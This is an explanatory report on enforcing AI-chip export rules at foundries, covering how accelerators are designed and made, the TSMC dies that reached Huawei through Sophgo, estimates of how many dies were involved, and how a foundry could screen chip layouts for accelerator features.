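# Enforcing AI chip rules at the foundry, whoever designs the chip

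## How AI chips are designed and made, and where rules can attach

An AI accelerator is a chip built to speed up the arithmetic involved in training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, but accelerators also include custom designs such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Both companies are chip designers without their own chip factories, so they pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to produce their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading accelerators.

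A government that wants to influence who gets AI accelerators or how they are used can place duties on the companies that design and sell them, and on the few factories that make them for all of those companies. The United States wrote specific duties for foundries in January 2025, after silicon that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, turned up in processors from Huawei, which US export rules had cut off from TSMC. How much such duties can achieve depends on how accelerators are designed and made, and on who could refuse to take part at each step.

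### From design to sale

Nvidia's Blackwell B200, a data-centre GPU announced in 2024, was designed in the usual way. Nvidia's engineers first settled the architecture, meaning how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits next to them and how data moves between the two. They described the circuit in code, then used specialised design software to turn the code into a layout, a geometric plan of every layer of transistors and wiring. They had to draw that plan for one process at one foundry, because each foundry has its own rules on shapes, spacings and standard parts. A designer that changes foundry late therefore has to redo much of the layout.

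A process node is a generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. The number does not give the physical size of every feature, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains. Blackwell GPUs use a version of TSMC's N4 process, which belongs to the 5-nanometre generation. Most later accelerators use N3, the 3-nanometre generation.

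At tape-out, the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry. Before that, the chip is a set of files. The foundry or a specialist supplier then makes the masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. Lithography machines project these patterns one after another onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, while other machines deposit material and etch it away. A wafer for an advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles and spends months in the factory. US rules call the company that does this work a "front-end fabricator". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary of the January 2025 rule, illustrates the term with the same steps of photolithography, etch and deposition.

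A finished wafer carries many copies of one circuit, which a saw separates into dies. A die is a single piece of patterned silicon that must be packaged before it can work as a processor. The B200 package holds two large dies side by side and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the dies with data far faster than ordinary memory. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and it comes from other companies. Three of them dominate the overall DRAM market. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) puts Samsung at 37.8 percent of third-quarter revenue, SK hynix at 28.7 percent and Micron at 20.6 percent.

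TSMC packages the B200 itself, using a technique called CoWoS that mounts dies and memory on a shared base of very fine wiring. Other chips go to a separate company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), which packages the finished dies and tests the resulting chips. In those cases, the foundry may never see the final product. A die could end up alone in a modest processor, or beside a second die and a large amount of HBM in a powerful one.

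After testing, the chips go to Nvidia, which sells them mostly through companies that build servers. Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them. The company that deals with the foundry is not always the one whose name is on the accelerator. Google has long relied on Broadcom, an American chip company, to help prepare its TPU designs for manufacturing. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, lists Broadcom with Nvidia and AMD among the customers driving demand for advanced manufacturing.

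A rule can attach at any of these handovers: from designer to foundry, foundry to packager, packager back to designer, or designer to buyer. Each handover involves a very different number of companies.

### Many designers, few factories

Designing an accelerator takes skilled engineers, licensed software and a lot of money, but a company need not already be in the chip business. Google was not, and it needed about fifteen months to design its first TPU and get it running in data centres in 2015.

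Manufacturing advanced chips is expensive and difficult. TSMC expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). Money alone is not enough, because a foundry also needs years of running and correcting its process to reach a good yield, meaning that a high enough share of the dies on each wafer work. Samsung has made chips for decades and is still trying to improve the yield of its 2-nanometre process. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) describes that improvement as the key to winning advanced orders. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the lithography machines for the finest layers.

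Companies that compete for customers rely on the same manufacturer for their AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are all moving to TSMC's N3 process during 2026, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips could take 86 percent of N3 capacity by 2027 and that TSMC will be unable to build enough capacity for at least two more years.

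Market-research firms measure the concentration by revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research covers the third.

| Foundry | Counterpoint Research, Q3 2026 | TrendForce, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% | 72.5% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| SMIC (China) | 5% | 5.4% |
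| Intel (United States) | not ranked | not ranked |

Intel is missing because its foundry still mostly makes chips for Intel itself. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter and subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company's total. If all of those internal sales belonged to the foundry, outside customers brought in about $0.4 billion, or under 1 percent of the market that Counterpoint Research measures. According to NDTV Profit's *Intel's Rosy Results Still Leave Questions About Customers*, Intel's executives would not confirm in July 2026 that any large outside customer had signed a contract, though its chief executive expected to have progress to show by early 2027.

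Lower figures for TSMC's market share also circulate. Zeng expected TSMC to take 44 percent of a wider market, "Foundry 2.0", in 2026. Digital Today's *TSMC dominance shows cracks boosting Samsung foundry opportunity* explains that Counterpoint Research's use of that term also covers packagers and companies that make their own non-memory chips.

The 75 percent figure is probably too low for accelerators, because it covers every kind of chip that foundries make, including the cheap parts for cars and household appliances that make up much of the smaller foundries' business. TSMC earned 79 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from processes at 7 nanometres and below, according to Market Business News. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found no other foundry with competitive volume at equivalent nodes. SMIC's share is likewise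 a poor guide to how many advanced accelerators it can make, which strongly affects how much production is beyond the reach of any US-backed rule.

The main argument for putting rules at the foundry is that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett, 2026). Barnett's *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, also judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already scattered around the world. The burden on the rest of the industry could also be small. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

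TSMC is not quite the only foundry for advanced AI chips, however. Zeng notes that Samsung has orders for at least one Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU, and a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with the carmaker Tesla. Both Samsung and Intel had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Elon Musk said in October 2026 that his companies would build and run their own AI chip complex, called Terafab. A duty on TSMC alone would push customers towards these alternatives, though slowly at first because they have so little spare advanced capacity.

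### What governance circuitry is meant to do

A government can forbid the sale of a chip without any special hardware. Once the chip is in a data centre, though, its owner controls the building, the network and the software, so an outsider has little evidence of where the chip is or what it computes. Governance circuitry is on-chip hardware that lets an outside party verify or limit a chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues describe several kinds, which they call hardware-enabled mechanisms.

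Attestation means that a chip produces a signed report about itself or its work. Suppose a developer has promised a regulator that it will keep a training run below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Each chip could count its operations and sign the total with a secret key stored inside it. The regulator could then check the signatures and add up the totals without seeing the model or the data. The sum would be too low if the developer left some chips out, so O'Gara and colleagues also discuss ways to verify which accelerators a cluster contains.

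Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has a valid licence. For example, a seller that does not fully trust a customer might ship it accelerators with a licence for three months of computation. The chip checks the licence's signature and keeps count of its use. If the seller or a regulator declines to issue another licence, the chip stops working once the current one is used up. The licensing is called "offline" because the chip does the checking itself and needs no internet connection.

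A server can check how far away a chip could be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could send a random number to a chip whose owner has declared it to be in Malaysia, and the chip would sign the number and send it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because networks also add delays.

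All of this assumes that the owner cannot extract the key or bypass the circuit. O'Gara and colleagues, who based their work on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, consider protection against tampering an unsolved problem, especially when the attacker is a state with the chip in its own laboratory.

### Rules on vendors and rules on factories

If the US government ordered only Nvidia to build location checks into its data-centre GPUs, a buyer who objected could get accelerators from another designer instead of trying to defeat the checks. This is an example of design-side substitution, which means escaping rules on named vendors' chips by using another designer's accelerator that carries no such mechanism or restriction.

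Google and Amazon already rent out their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, to customers who might otherwise use Nvidia's. Cerebras, founded in 2015, sells a processor the size of a whole wafer. *TSMC Widens Market Share Gap with Samsung* (Kim, 2026) reports forecasts that foundry revenue could exceed $169.5 billion in 2026, with growth driven by in-house chips from large technology companies and AI start-ups. A government could add Google, Amazon and Cerebras to its list of regulated designers, but it would have to keep adding names as new designers appeared. Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon would ignore the list, since a US regulator cannot order them to put anything in their chips.

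Switching from Nvidia's chips to another designer's takes engineering work, because much AI software is written for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. This is probably a bigger obstacle for small buyers than for the largest AI companies, some of which already run their models on chips from several designers.

Some rules on sellers avoid this gap, which arises when a duty applies to a named company, as a condition in one vendor's export licence would. US export controls, for example, define ECCN 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful data-centre AI chips, partly by total processing performance. This measure combines how fast a chip performs operations with the bit length of those operations. A chip with high enough figures falls into the category whoever designed it. But a performance limit works only if somebody checks the designer's claims about the chip.

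Most of these designers depend on the same few foundries, and foundry enforcement could use that dependence in two ways.

One approach is to make the foundry check its customers and their designs, and withhold the chips if the answers are wrong or missing. US law requires this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule in January 2025, called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule here, and tightened it in November 2026. It makes foundries and packagers presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise. The checks are meant to keep chips from forbidden buyers. They don't require permitted designers to put governance circuitry in their accelerators, so a customer who wants to avoid location checks on Nvidia's GPUs could still switch to a TPU.

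The other option is to make the foundry refuse to manufacture any advanced accelerator that lacks governance circuitry, whoever designed it. Nvidia, Google and the newest start-up would all face the same condition at tape-out, so a buyer could not avoid the circuitry by switching among them. This is a proposal, and no known law, in the United States or elsewhere, requires a foundry to reject a design for lacking such circuitry. O'Gara and colleagues present the circuitry as a set of tools that governments and developers may later choose whether to use.

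## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

TSMC used to make AI processors openly for Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones that also designs chips. In 2019 TSMC was producing Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator. The US government put Huawei under trade sanctions that year, and in 2020 it widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use such equipment, so the company could no longer supply Huawei without a US licence. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei after 15 September 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

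Huawei still had its chip designers but needed another factory, so it turned to the Chinese foundry SMIC, which made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone released in 2023. US officials doubted that SMIC could make such chips in large numbers. A new Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910B, began appearing in servers in 2022, and the Chinese internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 in 2023. According to heise online's *Surprise*, people commonly assumed until October 2024 that SMIC made the 910B as well.

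### Sophgo's orders and the teardowns

Sophgo split off in 2020 from Bitmain, a Chinese company best known for cryptocurrency-mining hardware. Sophgo had its own products, including AI chips for analysing video. Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list when it placed its orders. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) says in a letter to BIS dated 6 August that the orders at issue were placed in 2023 and 2024.

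A large AI die was a plausible order for Sophgo. In August 2024, a Taiwanese research institute described Sophgo as an affiliate of Bitmain and reported that Bitmain wanted to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips. But TSMC also had reasons to be careful with Sophgo. Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in 2021 and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting semiconductor engineers, and four defendants pleaded guilty.

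The diversion came to light in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B. In a teardown, analysts open the package and examine the dies for features that differ between factories' processes. TechInsights traced the main computing die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process meant for high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The packaging looked much like TSMC's CoWoS, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy.

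TSMC discovered on 11 October 2024 that chips it had made for one customer had ended up with Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official who spoke to AFP (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). It stopped shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Bloomberg reported the teardown on 22 October. Four days later, Freifeld and Potkin named the customer as Sophgo in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. Two people familiar with the matter had told them that Sophgo's orders matched the die on the 910B.

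Accounts differ on what alerted TSMC. One of Freifeld and Potkin's sources said that TSMC went to the US government after hearing of the TechInsights finding. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC alerted US to alleged Huawei chip order, chipmaker not under investigation* instead attributes the alert to a customer's order for a chip that resembled the 910B. Both could be true if TSMC searched its orders after hearing of the finding and recognised the design. Even if TSMC noticed the order on its own, its screening worked too late, because a die from earlier production was already inside a Huawei processor that an outside laboratory could take apart.

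The US Commerce Department first responded by ordering TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China, and TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would stop making their most advanced chips from 13 November, as *Further Chip Restrictions on China* recounts. On 15 January 2025, BIS announced that it was adding 16 entities, including Sophgo, to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods that fall under US export rules. BIS released the Foundry Due Diligence Rule the same day.

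Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, puts two of the 910B's computing dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently. If that is right, Huawei was using old stock, and the 910C is not evidence of a new leak.

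### What is known about Sophgo's part

The best-supported fact is that TSMC made the dies. TechInsights had already attributed a Huawei phone processor to SMIC, so it had a basis for telling the two foundries apart. This weakens one of the other possibilities heise online listed when the news broke, that SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. The finding also rests on more than one sample. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, all of which contained TSMC dies.

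The match with Sophgo's orders makes it hard to argue that Huawei bought the 910B dies before the 2020 cut-off and stored them, which was another possible explanation in October 2024. Huawei did stockpile TSMC chips before the cut-off, and it put one of them in a laptop released in late 2023. The public evidence for the match comes from unnamed sources, since TSMC has published neither the orders nor the layout. Still, TSMC cut off Sophgo, a paying customer, that October, which would be strange if the designs had differed.

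Sophgo has been accused of knowingly acting for Huawei, which it denied on 27 October 2024. It said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, that it complied with all applicable laws, and that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it was not involved. No court appears to have tested either side's account.

US politicians nevertheless treat the allegation as settled. The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), refers to an "intermediary shell entity". BIS was more careful when it listed Sophgo. It said that the 16 entities in the listing rule supplied Chinese public security users and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted in NTD's *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips*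 (2025). To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that it has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). The listing therefore isn't a finding that Sophgo passed dies to Huawei.

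Sophgo has a decent case. Bitmain relies on TSMC's advanced processes for its own products, so heise online found it surprising that a company tied to Bitmain would risk that relationship. Sophgo also has its own products and research centres, so "shell" describes it poorly.

But an innocent explanation has to account for the design as well as the missing goods. If Sophgo had ordered its own chip and a dealer had resold it, Huawei would have ended up with Sophgo's chip. TechInsights instead found the main computing die of Huawei's own accelerator. If the reported match is correct, somebody gave TSMC that design under Sophgo's name, and TSMC then made it in very large numbers. It's hard to see how this could happen without at least some people at Sophgo knowing, though who they were and what they had been told about the buyer is unknown.

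Freifeld and Potkin could not determine how the chip ended up on Huawei's processor. The suspected copy of CoWoS suggests that TSMC delivered wafers or bare dies and that a company in China packaged them, but there is no public record of who took delivery, who paid, or where the dies changed hands. TSMC's and Huawei's denials do little to narrow down the route. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei says it has not produced chips "via TSMC" since the US rule changed. Both statements could be literally true if TSMC sold to Sophgo and Huawei bought from someone else.

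### How many dies TSMC made

The lowest published estimate is more than 2 million 910B dies, all of which Huawei had by then. Gregory Allen attributes this figure to government officials in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, put the number at nearly 3 million in an April 2025 Reuters story, which the South China Morning Post carried as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Reuters did not explain how he reached that number.

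Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number of dies at 2.9 million, which they describe as enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. Those processors would use all 2.9 million dies (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000), with no allowance for dies spoiled in packaging, so the figures are for processors Huawei could attempt, not working ones. In a later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give "more than 2.9M" and call the stock a "die bank" that carried Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025.

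The letters from Congress don't provide an independent count. Warren's "potentially millions" is based on Reuters reporting, and the House Select Committee on China cites SemiAnalysis. The estimates also conflict less than they seem to, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum.

The committee also writes that TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. This number, too, comes from SemiAnalysis, but it offers a way to test the die counts. A foundry normally sells whole wafers, so the value of the orders limits how many dies Sophgo could have received:

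usable dies = (order value ÷ price per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

CSIS has figures for two of these inputs, the number of dies per wafer and the yield. It gives the area of a 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but rectangular dies leave unused space around its circular edge. CSIS also reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. At that rate, a wafer of 910B dies would contain about 33 good ones.

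The calculation also needs a wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. At an illustrative $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. These would carry 4 million dies, of which 1.66 million would be free of defects, enough for 830,000 pairs. CSIS's industry sources said that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave about 620,000 finished two-die processors.

This is below even the CSIS minimum, so at least one of the inputs is probably wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

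| Change to the trial calculation | Usable dies | Finished two-die processors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.66 million | 620,000 |
| Wafer price of $8,000 | 2.08 million | 780,000 |
| Wafer price of $12,000 | 1.38 million | 520,000 |
| Die yield of 70 percent | 2.80 million | 1,050,000 |
| Packaging survival of 90 percent | 1.66 million | 750,000 |

Die yield makes the biggest difference here, and 41.5 percent is probably too low. The die in Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU from 2020, was 826 square millimetres, about a quarter bigger than Huawei's. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the die area and D is the number of defects per unit area. A 41.5 percent yield for the A100 implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre, which would give the smaller Huawei die a yield of 49 percent. TSMC also had about three more years to improve the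 process before Sophgo's orders. If it had halved the defect density by then, the yield would be 70 percent. Some dies with minor faults may also have been usable.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the implied wafer price. If $500 million bought 2.9 million usable dies at a yield of 41.5 percent, TSMC would have sold about 87,000 wafers at $5,700 each. At 70 percent, it would have sold about 52,000 wafers at $9,700 each. For 2 million dies, the implied prices at those yields are $8,300 and $14,000. The SemiAnalysis figures for dies and dollars are therefore compatible if the yield was high or the wafers were cheap. The price range in the table is a guess, though, and the actual price could change the result as much as the yield does.

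The $500 million figure is uncertain. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, and a week before the SemiAnalysis article, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. A fine that large would require at least $500 million in transactions. If SemiAnalysis worked from the possible fine, its figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what Sophgo spent, and the die counts are easier to reach without a high yield.

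A total of 2 to 3 million dies therefore looks credible, but the order value cannot narrow the range further. If Huawei put all of them into 910Cs and a quarter failed in packaging, it would get between 750,000 and 1.1 million processors. For comparison, CSIS cites reports that Nvidia shipped China about 1 million H20s, the chip it designed for that market, in 2024.

### The check that failed

TSMC could have refused these orders on two grounds. The first was the buyer's identity. Huawei was on the Entity List but Sophgo was not, so a search for the customer's name would have turned up nothing. The search would have worked as intended, but it could only catch buyers who ordered under a listed name.

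The other was the chip's performance. By the time of the later orders, US rules required a licence to make the most powerful AI chips for any customer in China, listed or not. The House Select Committee on China describes the Ascend dies as controlled, which would mean that TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo had kept every die. Huawei's hidden role therefore cannot fully explain why the orders went ahead, because the chip's performance should also have stopped them.

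TSMC relied on its customer for information about the chip's specifications and final user. Before January 2025, the committee writes, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to a chipmaker about both. Sophgo's statements to TSMC are not public. But if TSMC delivered unpackaged dies, it never saw the finished processor and had to rely on Sophgo's account of what it would be and who would use it. However, TSMC did have the chip's layout, which was evidence that did not depend on Sophgo's honesty.

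Putting Sophgo on the Entity List stopped further orders in Sophgo's name, but another unlisted customer could still make the same kind of declaration. TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the committee. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei also had networking chips made at TSMC, as well as a data-centre processor on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. They blame poor screening, but they have not published evidence matching a chip from a teardown to an order, as was done with Sophgo.

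## What a foundry or packager can learn about a chip

The layout that TSMC received for the Sophgo order described every transistor and wire on the die. TSMC could manufacture the chip from it without knowing what the circuit did. To find out, someone would have had to analyse the circuit's function from a layout meant only for manufacturing.

### What changes hands at tape-out

The designer's software turns source code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then gives every gate and wire a position. The result is a GDSII file, which *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) defines as a geometric description of the finished layout. Before the masks are made, the foundry's software checks that the shapes in this file follow the rules of the manufacturing process, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says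 it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* explains.

The customer also chooses the process, and a specialised version such as N7HPC gives a hint about the chip. If the foundry tests dies while they are still on the wafer, the customer supplies the test signals to feed into each die and the responses a working die should give. The customer normally withholds the source code, the software that will run on the chip and the names of its own buyers.

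Much of the information in a chip's source code is lost by the time it becomes a layout. One line of code can multiply two 16-bit numbers, but in the netlist that line becomes more than a thousand gates, with nothing to label them as a multiplier. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents reverse-engineer circuits, lists names, hierarchy and word-level structure among the losses.

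A foundry that found every multiplier on a chip would still not know the chip's performance, which also depends on its clock speed. The US measure, total processing performance, is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. A die with 131,072 multipliers for 16-bit numbers would score about 4,200 at 1 gigahertz and 6,300 at 1.5 gigahertz. The designer can choose the clock speed after manufacture, within limits set by the circuit, which a foundry might be able to estimate. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) describes reconstructing the network that carries the clock signal across a chip, then using its structure and timing to infer what the designers intended.

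The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts that this is difficult. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, says that performance can be hard to assess from a design file and that contracts could prohibit foundries from analysing one. BIS prefers to rely on the process node, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors. TSMC's annual report for 2025 agrees that export controls often depend on features that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". Its *2024 Annual Report* stressed a different problem, TSMC's limited view of where chips go after delivery. Both arguments serve TSMC's interests by making it look less responsible for the Sophgo dies. BIS has no such interest, so its view that chips are hard to assess carries more weight.

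### Physical signs of an accelerator

A foundry can learn a good deal about a chip without working out the whole circuit. Data-centre accelerators tend to have several features that are visible in the layout, though each also occurs in ordinary chips.

| Sign | What it looks like in the layout | Ordinary chips that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Large die | An area of roughly 400 to 800 square millimetres | Gaming GPUs, server processors, network switches, large FPGAs |
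| Repeated arithmetic arrays | The same multiply-and-add block copied thousands of times | Gaming GPUs, FPGAs, and phone chips on a smaller scale |
| Large on-chip memory | Regular memory blocks over much of the die | Server processors, network switches |
| Connections for HBM | Dense contacts along an edge, with 1,024 or more data lines per stack | Some FPGAs, network processors and supercomputer processors |
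| Fast chip-to-chip links | Banks of high-speed transmitters and receivers | Network switches, FPGAs, server processors that work in pairs |

A foundry can't tell from the manufacturing process alone whether a chip is an AI accelerator. TSMC lists AI accelerators among the products made on its advanced nodes, along with consumer GPUs, server processors, networking chips and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after purchase).

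Die area is a weak sign of whether a chip is meant for AI. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, uses a die of about 750 square millimetres, larger than the Huawei die TSMC made. It also has thousands of arithmetic units, including some designed for AI. AI chips can also use smaller dies, which a foundry would miss if it looked only for dies as large as those in earlier AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C used two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to smaller dies to get a better yield from SMIC.

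HBM connections are probably the most useful single sign of an AI accelerator, because HBM is expensive and few ordinary products need it. Gaming cards, for example, usually use cheaper memory. But some accelerators, including those from Groq and Cerebras, keep their working data mainly in on-chip memory, so a screen that looked only for HBM would miss them. Checking for a combination of features works better. A large die with arithmetic arrays and HBM connections could still be an FPGA, but there are few enough innocent explanations that a foundry can ask the customer which one applies.

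### Working out what the circuit does

Recovering a circuit is easier for a foundry than for most researchers, who start from a finished chip. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and divided the recovery of a netlist into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging its layers, stitching the images together, identifying the wires and transistors, and extracting the netlist. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, and public research has fallen behind modern process nodes. A foundry already has the exact shapes of every layer and usually knows which standard gates the customer used, so it can skip most of this work and go almost straight to extraction.

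Working out what the gates do takes more judgement. One method uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning model for data made up of connected items. The software records each gate's type, its neighbours and its connections outside the circuit, and the model predicts which kind of block the gate belongs to. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), a tool called GNN-RE correctly classified more than 80 percent of gates in circuits containing multipliers, adders and control logic. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) describes a method that labels whole circuits as well as single gates, and *ReVEAL* (2025) applies graph neural networks to multipliers that design software has already optimised.

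A foundry looking for accelerators would be searching for large blocks, so it could tolerate errors in up to one gate in five if they were scattered. But the errors might be concentrated in the same kinds of circuit. A model that misidentifies one multiplier will probably misidentify every identical copy, and an accelerator contains thousands of them.

Screening has an easier goal than full reverse engineering. *RTLREX* (2026) says it is still hard to reliably recover compact source code from diverse circuits. It also describes existing tools that search a netlist for predefined functions, including addition and multiplication. If no function fits, an engineer has to interpret the circuit, but a foundry that only wants to count multipliers can leave the rest of the circuit unexplained.

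AI agents can already do some of this work alone. Zhou and colleagues designed a small accelerator for softmax, a calculation used throughout language models, and laid it out with an open 7-nanometre design kit. They removed the internal names and gave the layout to Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. In under ten minutes, the model extracted a netlist, corrected an error in its extraction, identified the main steps of the calculation and wrote new source code. The new code's outputs matched the original's over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

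That circuit had only about 1,900 gates, and a data-centre accelerator is millions of times larger. Repetition makes the accelerator easier to analyse than its size suggests. A layout file can store a repeated block once and refer back to it, so a foundry might need to analyse an arithmetic unit only once and then count the copies. A customer could instead write out every copy in full, but software can search for repeated patterns.

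Zhou and colleagues also asked agents to expose eight defects planted in a circuit of 2,072 cells. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed two of four valid runs starting from the layout and three of five starting from the netlist. They then tested whether disguising the netlist, by rearranging its gates without changing its function, made the defects harder to expose. GPT-6.1-sol passed three of four runs on the rearranged version and two of five on the comparison version. These samples are far too small to show that disguise never works. The agents also had an accurate specification of the circuit, which a dishonest customer would not provide.

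Published accuracy figures in this field deserve caution. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because few came with usable data and tools. A large foundry could measure accuracy itself, since it has made thousands of chips whose function is publicly known.

### Comparing a new layout with a known die

A foundry can also check whether a new design resembles one it already knows. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) discusses this as a threat to designers, because a foundry that made an earlier version of a chip still has that layout and can compare it with the new one to find the valuable changes. An honest foundry could use the same method to look for a forbidden customer's design.

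Comparing the shapes directly would catch a resubmitted file but miss even a modest redesign. Comparing floorplans, the size and arrangement of the main blocks, allows for small changes. Comparing netlists is more robust, because the connections between gates can stay the same even after software has moved every gate. *GNN4IP* (2021) describes a learned measure of circuit similarity intended to detect copying even when the copier has complicated the original to hide it.

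The foundry must still decide how much similarity is suspicious. Designers often buy ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory interfaces, from the same suppliers, so two unrelated chips can have a lot in common. The foundry also needs a good collection of reference designs, because a Huawei design it had never seen would not match anything in the collection.

TSMC did have a possible reference for the Sophgo order. It had made the computing die of Huawei's original Ascend 910, on a process called N7+, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. It is not public whether TSMC kept that die's design file or was allowed to use it for comparison. But the Sophgo die was made on N7HPC, which has different layout rules, so the shapes would have differed even if the circuit had stayed the same.

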